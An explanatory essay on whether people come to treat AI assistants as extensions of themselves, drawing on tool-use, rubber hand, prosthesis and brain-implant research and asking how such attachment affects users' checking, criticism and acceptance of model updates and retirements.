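# When Users Treat AI Assistants as Part of Themselves: What It Does to Oversight

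## What does it mean for a tool to become part of a person?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Many people consult an assistant throughout the day, and some come to experience it less as a service than as an extension of their own mind.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied a related experience in people who use hand tools, artificial limbs and, more recently, brain implants. The comparison matters for oversight, meaning people's ability to inspect, criticise, correct, replace or withdraw an AI system. Oversight depends on some distance between the person and the system. A user who takes an assistant's answer for her own thought may see no reason to check it, and a user who counts a model as part of himself may see a plan to withdraw it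 as a plan to take something from him. Whether either happens is an empirical question. Much of the confusion around it comes from the phrase "part of me", which people use to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "part of me"

When a person reaches for a cup in the dark, her brain relies on a working record of how long her arm is, how it is bent and where her hand is. Neuroscientists call this record the body schema. In *Tool-use*, a review of how tools alter the brain's representations of the body, Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) explain that the schema changes readily and works mostly outside awareness. It draws mainly on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. They contrast it with the body image, which is conscious and relies on vision (a person's idea of how long her arms look, for instance). So when a tool changes the body schema, its user may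 have nothing to report, and the evidence has to come from how she moves or misjudges a touch rather than from what she says.

Body ownership is the feeling, which people can report, that an arm or an object is part of one's own body. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, describe ownership in general as a feeling of "mineness", and they apply the word to thoughts as well as limbs. The wider use matters here because an assistant has no limb that a user could feel is theirs. Some psychiatric patients report thoughts in their heads that do not seem to be theirs, which clinicians call thought insertion, so a thought can evidently occur without the feeling of mineness. Studies of limbs cannot show whether people can also have that feeling about a sentence that a machine wrote.

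The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action or its effects, which a driver has towards a car but a passenger does not. Braun and colleagues point out that people can feel it about the purpose of a movement as well as the movement itself. Someone who presses a button to book a flight feels that she booked the flight, though software did nearly all the work. They also cite a distinction between the feeling of agency, which is thin, unreflective and accompanies a movement, and the judgement of agency, which is a belief about who did something and depends on context and background knowledge. With AI assistants, the judgement is the more interesting of the two. A user who types a request and gets back an essay knows she typed the request, but whether she thinks she wrote the essay depends on what she believes about writing.

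Self-extension, the sense least tied to the body, means counting an external thing as part of who one is or of one's own abilities. The idea became widely used through consumer research, where Russell Belk argued in a 1988 article, "Possessions and the Extended Self", that people regard their possessions as parts of themselves. Belk acknowledged that the premise was old. Ladik, Carrillat and Tadajewski (2015), in *Belk's (1988) "Possessions and the extended self" Revisited*, credit him with synthesizing earlier work and broadening the extended self to include places, other people, things that a group holds in common, and even vital organs.

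Within a year, Joel Cohen, another consumer researcher, objected that the concept was all-encompassing, could not be identified empirically and explained nothing. Ladik and colleagues attributed almost all of this to Cohen's positivism and pointed to the later influence of Belk's article, including 934 citations by their count. The citations show that researchers found the idea worth invoking, but Cohen could still be right that it explains nothing. If the extended self includes friends, cities and kidneys, learning that it also includes an assistant barely helps us predict what the user will do next. The narrower definition is more useful because it covers only what a person counts among her own traits or abilities. An assistant would qualify if, say, she answered yes to "Can you write in Spanish?" because she counted the assistant's ability as her own.

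One of these four can be present without the others. Suppose a woman spends ten minutes using a borrowed walking cane to fish her keys out from behind a radiator, then puts the cane down. For a short while afterwards, her brain may keep planning her reach as though her arm were longer than it is. Experimenters have measured this after-effect in people who had used mechanical grabbers. If so, her body schema has changed, but she is no longer controlling the cane, never felt that it was part of her body, and wouldn't mention it if asked to describe herself.

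Later she picks up the cane again and uses the handle to press a lift button that she could have reached anyway. Pressing the button gives her a sense of agency. There is little reason to expect her body schema to change, though, because a longer reach seems to be what changes it, and the cane did not extend hers here. In *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation*, a study of canes, Jahanian Najafabadi and Hommel (2026) warn against treating ownership, agency and changes in the body schema as the same thing. They report that people can feel in control of a cane without much feeling that it belongs to their body.

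Body ownership on its own is the hardest case to find in a cane. A full feeling of ownership usually needs an object with the shape of a body part, as Braun and colleagues note. Still, one can picture a man who has walked with the same cane for thirty years and who flinches when a stranger kicks it, as if the kick had landed on him. He did not cause the movement, so agency is absent. He may hate the cane and refuse to let it say anything about who he is. And the flinch does not require any change in how his brain plans a reach. (The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont, whose scheme Martel and colleagues adopt, would call the flinch affective embodiment, and would want to see evidence about movement and space as well before calling the cane fully embodied.)

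Examples of self-extension alone are easy to find. A retired mountain guide keeps the walking stick he used for work above his fireplace. He has not held it since spring, and it is not part of his body, but he could not describe himself honestly without mentioning it.

Researchers use "incorporation" to mean that a person or their brain comes to treat a device as part of the body or the self. The term means little unless researchers specify which of these changes occurred and how they measured it. If a user's body schema, the brain's model of the body, represents a longer arm, that is not evidence that her idea of herself has changed. Some philosophers also argue that a notebook or a phone can literally be part of its owner's mind, but that is a claim about what minds are, and it could be true of someone who doesn't feel that the object is part of her.

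### Mine, me and my friend

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Students can feel this way about a particular seat in the library. *Human bodies in virtual worlds*, a 2025 review of virtual-reality research, distinguishes this feeling about external objects from body ownership, the feeling that one's body is one's own, and attributes the two to different neural mechanisms. They are easy to confuse because people use "my" for both body parts and possessions.

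Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2003) argue in *The State of Psychological Ownership* that people can feel that immaterial things, as well as material ones, are theirs. They trace this feeling to a wish to be effective, a need for identity and a need for a home. It usually grows out of controlling the thing, knowing it intimately and putting effort into it. A person can easily do all three with an assistant. She gives it orders many times a day, learns which phrasings get good results, and may spend weeks writing instructions for it and correcting its habits. She can do all this without owning the model, and no ordinary user of ChatGPT owns it.

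Writers on the subject often treat psychological ownership and self-extension as the same thing. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), for example, defines psychological ownership as a relation in which a person experiences the object as an extension of the self. The two overlap, but a student who finds someone else in her library seat is cross without feeling that there is now less of her. Bergh and Vassar also asked students about the code they had handed in, not about ChatGPT itself. A person can feel that an essay is hers but the assistant is not, or the reverse, so a questionnaire about the output is weak evidence of how she feels about the assistant.

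Attachment, by contrast, is an emotional bond with something that a person experiences as a separate being. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026) quoted a user who wrote that the company was evicting "an entire cohort of digital beings". This is a clear case of attachment. The user described the withdrawal as an eviction, which can only happen to someone else, and nothing in the post suggests that the user counted GPT-4o as part of themselves. One post does not show how common the sentiment is.

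A person may grieve for an assistant as she would for a friend without ever treating it as an extension of her own mind. Another may have no fondness for it but feel stupid without it. These two people would probably behave differently. Someone who loses a friend keeps her abilities, whereas losing an extension of oneself should feel like losing an ability. Someone may also check everything a dear but unreliable friend says, but it is less obvious why she would check a thought that seemed to be her own. Belk's broad concept, which counts other people as part of the self, cannot distinguish these cases, and that is a second reason to prefer the narrower one. In practice, the same user may have both kinds of tie, and it is often unclear from an angry post about a lost model which kind the user is reacting to.

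Heavy use, trust and affection do not prove that a tool has become part of a person. An accountant can spend nine hours a day in a spreadsheet program she detests, and most travellers trust a railway timetable without regarding it as part of themselves.

### What an assistant consists of

It is also unclear what exactly a user would be taking into herself. The assistant's name covers a model that produces the answers, instructions that shape them, a stored memory of the user, and an interface. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which the user writes directly, from memory, which builds up from past chats, saved details, files and connected services such as email. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) tells users that the assistant can take on a "personality" and adapts to their guidance. A user may therefore have created some of the character she has grown used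 to.

These parts can change separately. An update is a change to a model or its settings while the service continues under the same name. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began adding a new model, GPT-6, to ordinary chats on 7 October, along with a new interface that mixes text with diagrams and interactive tools. It did not change the models behind its Work and Codex tools. Three weeks later, some subscribers got a new interface to the same memory when they became able to text their "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations.

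Retirement, which developers also call deprecation, is the withdrawal of a model from service. It usually leaves the user's own material in place. After GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains, and programmers could still use the old model through the API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own software. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retirement almost never means complete deletion, though that is probably little comfort to someone who knows the model only through the app. A company can also retire what users have set up rather than the model itself. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* describes a plan to retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people have set up for a particular purpose with their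 own instructions and tools. The company intends to help users move these into a replacement format.

All this makes "the assistant" a rather unstable thing to identify with. A user who feels the assistant is part of her because of its stored memory and her own instructions might lose little when the developer retires a model. If that feeling depends on how the model thinks and writes, she could lose most of it overnight, even though she can still read all her old conversations.

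### Who oversees what

The most local form of oversight is a user checking an answer, which here means judging it by evidence or reasoning independent of the assistant, such as by opening the source, running the code or redoing the sum. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count. Looking at where a personalised answer came from can be useful, but it does not count either. ChatGPT may list the past chats or files that contributed to a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped it, and even a complete list would not show that the answer was right.

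Developers oversee a model by correcting or withdrawing it, and users have some say in this. OpenAI (2026) recounts that it restored GPT-4o after first withdrawing it because some paying subscribers said they needed more time and preferred the old model. The February retirement was its second attempt. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that in November 2026 users responded to the end of another model by complaining that its replacement was inferior. Such complaints might be accurate reports of a worse product, and a developer who dismissed them all as grief would lose that information.

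Members of the public, including journalists, researchers and regulators, also criticise a model, publicise its failures or argue that it should be withdrawn. They need an audience willing to listen, which would be harder to find if many users took an attack on the model as an attack on themselves.

Self-extension could therefore affect four outcomes: whether users check the assistant's output, how they take criticism of the model, how they respond when the developer updates it, and how they respond when the developer retires it. The direction of the effect is not obvious. People sometimes take more care over what they regard as their own, so a user who felt the assistant's mistakes were her own might check its output more carefully than other users do.

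## Does the brain treat tools and artificial limbs as parts of the body?

The brain treats tools and artificial limbs as parts of the body to some extent. Using a long tool for a few minutes changes how people reach and where they locate a touch on their arm, which is decent evidence that the body schema changes. There is much less evidence that the brain treats the tool like a hand. If it did, the effect should be clearest in people who have worn an artificial hand for years, but their brain scans mostly suggest that the brain does not treat the artificial hand like a real one.

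### Monkeys with rakes

Macaques rarely use tools on their own, but they can learn to pull in food with a rake after about two weeks of training. Atsushi Iriki's group trained macaques to do this and recorded from single neurons in a part of the brain that processes both touch and vision. Many of the neurons were bimodal, meaning that they fired both when something touched the monkey's hand and when the monkey saw something near the hand. Such a neuron's visual receptive field is the region where seeing something can make it fire. Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura reported in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996) that, during tool use, these fields changed to include the whole length of the rake or all the space the monkey could now reach with it.

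These neurons seemed to represent the hand as extending to the tip of the rake, and Iriki (2001) later described them in similar terms. Merely holding the rake did not have this effect, so the change appeared to depend on using it.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that the experiment cannot support this reading. It used only two monkeys. The experimenters tested each neuron by moving food towards and away from the hand of an animal that had just been raking in food, so the neuron may have been responding to the prospect of eating. It may also have been responding to small muscle movements, which the experimenters did not record. The visual responses disappeared when the food was replaced with something inedible, which would be unexpected if the neurons were mapping space. And if the brain treated the rake's tip as the end of the hand, the field should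 have grown by a predictable distance, but the experimenters did not measure the growth precisely.

Makin and Krakauer's more basic objection is that these neurons track the space near the hand, so a change in their behaviour is at best indirect evidence about how the brain represents the hand or the rake.

Most of this looks fair as criticism of that experiment, but the worry about food does not apply to a later study of a woman with brain damage. *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* (Berti, 2021) describes the case. The woman had spatial neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice one side of the world, but hers affected only things within arm's reach. When Berti and Francesca Frassinetti asked her to mark the middle of a nearby line, she ignored its left side. She did much better with a distant line and a laser pointer. But when she used a long stick instead, the neglect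 came back, as if the stick had turned far space into near space. This is one patient, and the result is again about space around the body, so the more basic objection still applies.

### Reaching with a longer arm

Experiments on healthy people test the body schema more directly, because they measure how people move and where they feel their limbs are. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009), Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues filmed volunteers picking up a block by hand, had them do it repeatedly with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, and then filmed them using the bare hand again. After they used the grabber, their hands reached a lower top speed, took longer to reach it, and took longer to complete the movement, but their grip did not change. According to the later study *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action*, people with naturally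 long arms move in roughly the same way.

The first experiment had 14 participants, and a second with 18 reproduced nearly all of the result. A third group of 17 trained with a wrist weight as heavy as the grabber (300 g) and showed no change, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the result. Those who trained with the grabber also pointed at things differently, although they had never practised pointing with it. The effects lasted throughout testing, which took about 10 to 15 minutes.

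People might reach more slowly just because they are more hesitant. Cardinali and colleagues' fourth experiment mostly avoids this problem because it does not depend on speed. They blindfolded 12 people, touched them on the elbow, wrist or middle fingertip of the right arm, and asked them to point with the left hand to the place above the touch. After using the grabber, people placed the elbow and the fingertip farther apart than before.

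The arm-midpoint task tests the same idea with a single judgement. A blindfolded person points to what feels like the midpoint between her elbow and the tip of her middle finger. Researchers divide the distance from the elbow to that point by the true length. If the length is 45 cm and she points 24 cm from the elbow, she scores about 53 per cent, which suggests that the arm feels longer than it is. Sposito, Bolognini and colleagues (2012) found in *Extension of perceived arm length following tool-use* that the felt midpoint moved towards the hand after 15 minutes with a 60 cm tool. It did not move after training with a 20 cm tool, which was too short to be useful. A control experiment showed that the shift did not come simply from feeling the whole arm to be farther forward. Sposito's earlier doctoral thesis, *The spatial metric representation of body parts* (2010), reported that the dominant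 and non-dominant arms were equally prone to the change.

The midpoint does not always move towards the hand. In a later experiment, people used the same tool with mostly wrist or mostly shoulder movements, and the midpoint moved towards the joint they had mostly used. A feeling that the arm is longer therefore cannot fully explain the shift. That feeling explains the touch results more easily. *Tool-use reshapes the boundaries of body and peripersonal space representations* reports that people who had used a one-metre tool felt their forearm to be longer and narrower, rather like the tool, while a pointing task without the tool did not have the same effect.

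None of these changes seems to affect what people believe about their bodies. After using a grabber, people misjudged the length of their forearm when an experimenter touched the relevant points, but not when the experimenter named them. In the blindfolded study mentioned above, people's reaching changed but their explicit estimates of forearm length did not. Not every measure shows an effect, as the title of *Using a Stick Does Not Necessarily Alter Judged Distances or Reachability* indicates.

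Makin and Krakauer conclude that there is no strong scientific evidence for the intuition that a tool becomes an extension of the body. But their argument about tools concerns brain recordings and scans, not Cardinali's reaching experiments. Those experiments support the more modest claim that for a while after a person uses a long tool, their brain plans movements and locates touches as if their arm were longer. The brain may do this without representing the tool as an arm.

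### The rubber hand

The standard experiment on body ownership is the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1998. A person sits with one hand hidden and looks at a rubber hand in a plausible position in front of them, while an experimenter strokes the hidden hand and the rubber one with brushes. If the strokes are simultaneous, many people report that the rubber hand feels like their own. When asked where their real hand is, they also tend to place it closer to the rubber one, a shift researchers call proprioceptive drift. Both effects are usually weaker if the strokes are out of time.

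Berti points out that people in the illusion know the hand is not theirs. They can also still reach accurately with the real hand, even while misreporting where it is. This is nearly the opposite of the grabber results, since tools change how people reach but mostly don't change what they report about their bodies. It is one reason many researchers treat body ownership and the body schema as separate.

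The separation is not complete, though, because a strong enough conviction of ownership can apparently affect the body schema too. Berti's group studied patients who, after brain damage, sincerely believed that another person's arm was their own whenever it lay where theirs should be. They did not mistake a rubber hand for their own. Each patient watched the other person's arm collect objects from a table with long pliers. Afterwards, the patients placed the midpoint of their own forearm closer to the hand, as healthy people do after using a tool, even though the patients had not used the pliers themselves.

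The psychologist Peter Lush argued in *Demand Characteristics Confound the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2020) that healthy people in the illusion may mostly be reporting what the setting leads them to expect, rather than feeling anything unusual. He described the procedure to people who had not been through it and asked what they would expect to feel. They expected to feel more ownership of the rubber hand when the strokes were simultaneous than when they were mistimed, which is the pattern experimenters had taken as proof of the illusion. In a separate study the same year, Lush and colleagues found that people who responded more strongly to suggestion also reported a stronger illusion.

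Ehrsson and colleagues replied in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022), which reanalysed Lush's data and found that suggestible people gave higher ratings whether or not the strokes were in time. Suggestibility did not predict the difference between the two conditions, which is what researchers normally count as the illusion. Lush's group answered that subtracting one condition from the other does not remove the effect of expectation if people expect the two to differ. This point about method seems right, but it does not show that expectation produces the whole effect. Suggestion probably accounts for some of what people report, but nobody has settled how much. Measuring drift does not entirely avoid the problem, since it usually depends on people saying where they feel their hand is.

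### Tweezers, pliers and skill

Weser and Proffitt (2019), in *Tool Embodiment*, combined tools and rubber hands in one experiment. The participant and the false hand each held the same kind of tool, and the experimenter stroked the tips of both tools for three minutes. An earlier study had produced drift this way with chopsticks but not with a teacup. Weser and Proffitt suspected that the tool's action has to match the movement of the user's hand. Tweezers meet this condition because the user pinches with thumb and finger to make them pinch the object. Needle-nose pliers also pinch, but the user works them by squeezing with the whole hand.

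The results partly supported the idea. Among 66 people holding pliers, simultaneous stroking did not produce reliably more drift than the control conditions. Among 72 people holding tweezers, it did so only in the 35 who said they used tweezers often. Even then, in the condition meant to produce the illusion, people gave slightly negative ratings on average to statements that the rubber hand and its tool were part of their body.

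These results don't justify the claim that output "must" match input. Only 8 of the 66 people in the pliers group were frequent users, so a lack of practice could explain the missing effect just as well as a mismatch could. When Weser and Proffitt pooled the two experiments, the effect of simultaneous stroking did not differ significantly between the tools, and the link with frequent use narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). They also accept that a mismatched tool can change how the brain represents the hand. In other researchers' work, pliers altered the represented length of the fingers. A match may help the brain update where the hand is, but practice looks at least as promising an explanation for the missing effect.

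### Does an artificial hand become a hand?

A prosthesis, or artificial limb, should be the best case for tool embodiment because it replaces a body part, often looks like one, and some people wear it all day. Engineers have hoped that making prostheses feel more like real hands would stop people from abandoning them. Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020) tested part of the assumption behind this hope in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*

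Maimon-Mor and Makin scanned 32 people who were missing a hand, some from birth and some after amputation, and 24 people with two hands. Participants looked at pictures of hands, tools and two kinds of prosthesis. Cosmetic prostheses resemble hands but cannot grip, while active ones can grip, and many look more like tools (a metal hook, for instance). For each kind of picture, they recorded the pattern of activity in a visual area that responds strongly to bodies, then calculated the distance between the patterns. A smaller distance meant that the brain responded more similarly to the two kinds of picture.

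They compared two hypotheses, each with its own index:

- If the brain embodies a prosthesis as a hand, both kinds of prosthesis should produce patterns closer to the hand pattern in users than in people with two hands. The hand-similarity index measures how much closer the prosthesis patterns are to hands than to tools.
- If the brain forms a separate category, cosmetic prostheses should move away from hands, active ones should move away from tools, and the two should move towards each other. The prosthesis-similarity index rises as this happens.

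The groups did not differ significantly in hand similarity (t(54) = 0.47, p = 0.64). A small study can miss a real difference, so Maimon-Mor and Makin also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.2, meaning the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. People who used their prosthesis more did not show more hand-like patterns either (correlation = −0.03).

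Prosthesis users and people with two hands differed on prosthesis similarity (t(54) = −2.55, p = 0.01). In people with two hands, cosmetic prostheses grouped with hands and hooks with tools, much as their looks would suggest. In prosthesis users, the two kinds of prosthesis grouped together. This grouping was stronger in people who used a prosthesis more in daily life (r = 0.43), as measured by a score combining wearing time and everyday tasks. The correlation accounts for a bit under a fifth of the variation between people and does not show whether use causes the grouping. A few users had seen a different type of active prosthesis from everyone else. When the researchers corrected for this, the difference between the groups fell short of significance (p = 0.067), but the correlation with use remained.

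All those pictures showed other people's prostheses, and embodiment might apply only to a person's own. So 26 of the participants also saw pictures of the prosthesis they had brought with them. Their brains represented it as less like a hand than two-handed people's brains represented a similar prosthesis. This is the strongest evidence against the simple view, which predicts that users' brains would represent their own prosthesis as more like a hand.

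Two years earlier, the same laboratory had published an apparently opposite result. In *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, van den Heiligenberg, Orlov and colleagues (2018) found that hand-selective visual areas responded more strongly to pictures of prostheses in people who used a prosthesis more. The correlation between use and response was 0.52 for pictures of a person's own prosthesis and 0.51 for pictures of someone else's active prosthesis. Among people with two hands, some of whom lived or worked with prosthesis users, seeing prostheses in use more often was not associated with a stronger response. Van den Heiligenberg and colleagues described their finding as a basis in the brain for prosthesis embodiment.

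The two results are compatible, because the 2018 study measured how strongly a brain area responded and the 2020 study measured the pattern of the response. An area that normally responds to hands may respond strongly to a hook, but in a different pattern than it does to a hand. Both papers list the same participants, so the later study examines the earlier finding more closely but doesn't test it on new people.

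Other evidence for a separate category comes from London litter-pickers, who use a gripping tool all day. Makin and Krakauer report that these workers' brains distinguish the gripper from a hand more sharply than novices' brains do. They think this makes sense because a tool behaves so differently from a hand that a skilled user may need a separate representation to control it well. Makin's laboratory did most of this work, so replication by groups with no stake in the argument would help.

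The findings are also limited in scope because they come mainly from still pictures and visual areas of the brain. Areas that plan movement might treat a prosthesis differently. Maimon-Mor and Makin allow that the brain might represent it as a body part other than a hand. They also note that their group found that people who used their prostheses more felt and reacted more as if the prosthesis were part of them, although one-handed people as a group were neutral about statements that it was. The scans are therefore evidence against the claim that the brain represents an artificial hand as a hand, but they do not show that users are wrong when they say it feels like part of them.

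Extra limbs raise a slightly different question because they don't replace a missing part. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural body representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode, Makin and colleagues trained people for five days to use a robotic thumb worn beside the little finger and controlled with the toes. The wearers became skilful and increasingly reported that the thumb felt like part of their body. Brain scans, however, showed that the representations of the natural hand's fingers had become slightly less distinct from one another. Using a device can evidently change how the brain represents the body without the brain representing the device as an extra finger.

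### When a tool goes unnoticed

Much of the intuition that tools become part of us probably comes from a different experience, called transparency in use, in which a user attends to the task and no longer notices the tool. A practised driver, for example, thinks about the road and not the steering wheel. The philosopher Martin Heidegger described this experience with the example of a hammer, which a carpenter notices mainly when something is wrong with it.

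Dotov, Nie and Chemero tried to detect the change experimentally in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (2010). Volunteers used a computer mouse to control an object on a screen, and the experimenters disrupted the connection between the mouse and the object for a few seconds. While the mouse worked properly, the small fluctuations in people's hand movements formed a pattern called 1/f or pink noise, in which slow variations are larger than quick ones and each movement is related to much earlier ones. Some researchers regard this pattern as a sign that the parts of a system work as a single unit. The pattern weakened during the disruption. Dotov and colleagues concluded that the person and the mouse had formed one system, and that the disruption broke it up and made the mouse an object of attention.

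The experiment does capture how a fault makes people notice a tool again, but the inference from pink noise to a single system of person and tool is shaky. Someone fighting a faulty mouse will move differently for many reasons, and pink noise turns up in many systems that involve neither minds nor tools. The experiment also did not measure the body schema or body ownership, and transparency can occur without them. For example, people stop noticing their glasses within minutes of putting them on, but few would say the glasses had become part of their eyes.

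### What favours incorporation, and what heavy use shows

The conditions that favour incorporation depend on the kind of incorporation. The clearest requirement for a change in the body schema is that the person acts with the tool. *How Tool-Use Shapes Body Metric Representation* compared people who moved a tool themselves with people whose arms were moved by a robot, and the perceived midpoint of the arm shifted only with active movement. Watching someone else use the tool does not seem to make the arm feel longer either. It also helps if the tool extends what the limb can do, as the 60 cm tool did and the 20 cm one did not. The limb matters too. In *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, Zigrino, Zivi and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which training with a rake changed the body schema for the hand but not for the foot.

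Control probably matters in its own right. *The sense of agency shapes body schema and peripersonal space* linked changes in the body schema to people's feeling of controlling a virtual hand on a screen beyond their reach. Jahanian Najafabadi and Hommel found something similar with a real tool, in 43 blindfolded volunteers who had never used a cane before. The behavioural measures, especially errors in judging how far the volunteers could reach, were more consistently associated with the feeling of controlling the cane than with the feeling of owning it.

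Body ownership has different requirements. The object must have the right shape, and it also seems to need to lie in a plausible position and be touched in the same way and at the same time as the real body part. Most tools have the wrong shape, which fits Berti's conclusion that using a tool does not change the feeling of ownership.

These lists are provisional. Zigrino and colleagues reviewed 31 experiments on the body schema and found that researchers often define it differently and test it in ways that are hard to compare. They also found too little research on whether short-lived changes become lasting ones. This is a serious gap in understanding tools that people use for years, because most laboratory evidence concerns the minutes after a training session.

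Hours of use alone do not explain whether the brain treats a tool or artificial limb as part of the body. Cardinali's volunteers changed how they reached after a brief session with a grabber, so extended use is not necessary. Among Maimon-Mor and Makin's participants, people who used their prosthesis more represented prostheses as a more separate category, and use had no relation to how similar those representations were to those of hands. Extended use is therefore not sufficient either, at least for the brain to represent a prosthesis like a hand.

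The evidence on what people feel is less clear. Gouzien, de Vignemont and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability and the sense of embodiment in amputees using prostheses*, questioned 12 prosthesis users, seven of whom wore the device for at least 12 hours a day. The researchers stressed how differently these seven experienced their prostheses, and their scores for how well the device worked in daily tasks ranged from 2.5 to 7.1 out of 10. But heavy use was a fairly good guide to appropriation in this small group, since all seven gave the maximum rating for how far they had made the prosthesis their own, and people who wore theirs less gave lower ratings. Appropriation is arguably closer to psychological ownership than to body ownership, although one of the seven described her prosthesis as inseparable from her. It is also unclear which came first. People may feel that a device is theirs because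 they wear it all day, wear it all day because it already feels like theirs, or do both because it fits comfortably. The man with the lowest score had a short stump that made fitting difficult, wore his prosthesis mainly for fishing, and said he got on very well without it.

Familiarity can also produce the same result as incorporation on a behavioural test. Zigrino and colleagues describe a study in which people judged whether pictures showed a left or a right hand, and did better when the hand was holding a smartphone. The experimenters suggested that the body schema had come to include the phone. But most people have seen a phone in a hand thousands of times, and that alone might make the picture easier to recognise.

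## What happens when an incorporated device is taken away?

Losing a device that has come to feel like part of oneself can apparently cause grief that lasts for years. The best evidence comes from one Australian woman, who lost a brain implant after its maker ran out of money. Her implant was more like an AI assistant than a rake or an artificial hand is, because it gave her advice and left her to decide how to act. But researchers have seldom asked other people who lost implants how the loss affected their sense of self, and many people who have lost an arm choose not to wear an artificial one.

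### An implant that gave warnings

Many people with epilepsy cannot tell when a seizure is coming. In 2010 and 2011, doctors in Melbourne enrolled patients in a trial of an implant designed to warn them. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (2013) that eligible patients had two to 12 disabling seizures a month despite drug treatment. NeuroVista, a Seattle company, made the device and funded the trial. Surgeons implanted it in 15 people.

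The device warned of seizures but did nothing to stop them. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity, and wires under the skin carried the signal to a unit in the chest, which sent it to a hand-held receiver. The researchers used recordings of each patient's seizures to build an algorithm for that patient. According to HealthDay's *Implanted Device Accurately Predicts Seizure Onset*, patients moved on to the advisory stage only if the high-risk warnings preceded at least 65 per cent of their seizures. AANS Neurosurgeon's *Impact of brain computer interfaces on human identity early findings* reports that the display used a red light for high risk, white for intermediate and blue for low, along with a sound and a vibration.

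A patient who got a warning could lie down somewhere safe or take fast-acting medication. The journalist Christine Kenneally describes in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) how Rita Leggett, who received her implant at 49, used these warnings. When her first alert came at the hairdresser's, she expected a seizure in about 15 minutes, so she went home and got into bed. She later took medication whenever the warning light came on, early enough for her body to absorb it, and she stopped having seizures.

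This made the advice hard to check. If Leggett took a pill and no seizure followed, she could not tell whether the pill had worked or the warning had been a false alarm. She could have found out by ignoring some warnings, but that risked a seizure, and one had already broken her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. The sensitivity threshold gave her some reason to trust the warnings, but it concerned the algorithm's past record, not the accuracy of any particular red light. Kenneally reports that the device was remarkably effective for three of the ten patients who completed the trial, including Leggett.

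### What six of the patients said

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 patients, five in person and one by email. Four of the six felt more in control of their lives. Patient 1, for instance, gained the confidence to do what he wanted, such as play cricket, but did not think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and did not regard the technology as an integral part of themselves.

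Patient 6 felt very differently. "It was me, it became me," she said of the device, and "with this device I found myself." She slept better, and she could bake or take a bath without worrying about a seizure. Much of this fits self-extension, since she counted what the device let her do among her own abilities. But she probably felt some attachment too, because she compared the device to a teddy bear that was there every night, and a teddy bear comforts someone as a thing separate from them. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the device fused with part of her body, but they had only interviews and did not measure her body schema. They also cite her remark that "nothing could stop me" as an example of a distorted view of one's own capacities.

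A device can change how a person sees herself without becoming part of her, as happened with Patient 3. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it did not exist, but now she had to carry a receiver that was "always beeping and always red". She felt sick all the time instead of only during a seizure, felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and became depressed. Gilbert and colleagues think the warnings clashed with her picture of herself as someone who was not epileptic.

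Gilbert and colleagues found a changed sense of self only in Patients 3 and 6. *Narrative Devices*, a philosophical paper that returns to the same interviews, argues that they defined effects on identity too narrowly and underrated the role of information. That may be right, since a patient who learns from a red light that she is ill more often than she thought has learned something about who she is, whatever she feels about the light. But under a wider definition, an effect on identity would be even weaker evidence that a patient had incorporated the device.

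Kenneally also met Hannah Galvin, another participant who hated her implant. Her account is so close to Patient 3's that they may be the same person, so counting them as two cases would be risky. Galvin's device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and she was enormously relieved when surgeons took the device out.

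Leggett's device and Galvin's both worked, but only Leggett incorporated hers, so accurate advice evidently does not guarantee incorporation. One difference may be that Leggett could do something useful with a warning, whereas Galvin's warnings, at about a hundred a day, came too often for her to go home to bed after each one.

### Patient 6 is almost certainly Rita Leggett

In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report interviews with one participant in the trial over six years. With the implant, she had felt more capable of acting and deciding for herself. After its removal, she described lasting trauma and a break in her sense of herself as someone who could act. Gilbert and his colleagues believe this is the first reported case of its kind.

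The woman in this case appears to be Patient 6. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* names Rita Leggett as the woman in a case report that Gilbert co-authored. Kenneally says that Leggett was the sixth and last patient Gilbert reached, and that she told him "With the device, I found myself", almost word for word what Patient 6 said. Other writers call her Patient R. The 2023 paper therefore adds years of follow-up to the 2017 interviews, but not a second person.

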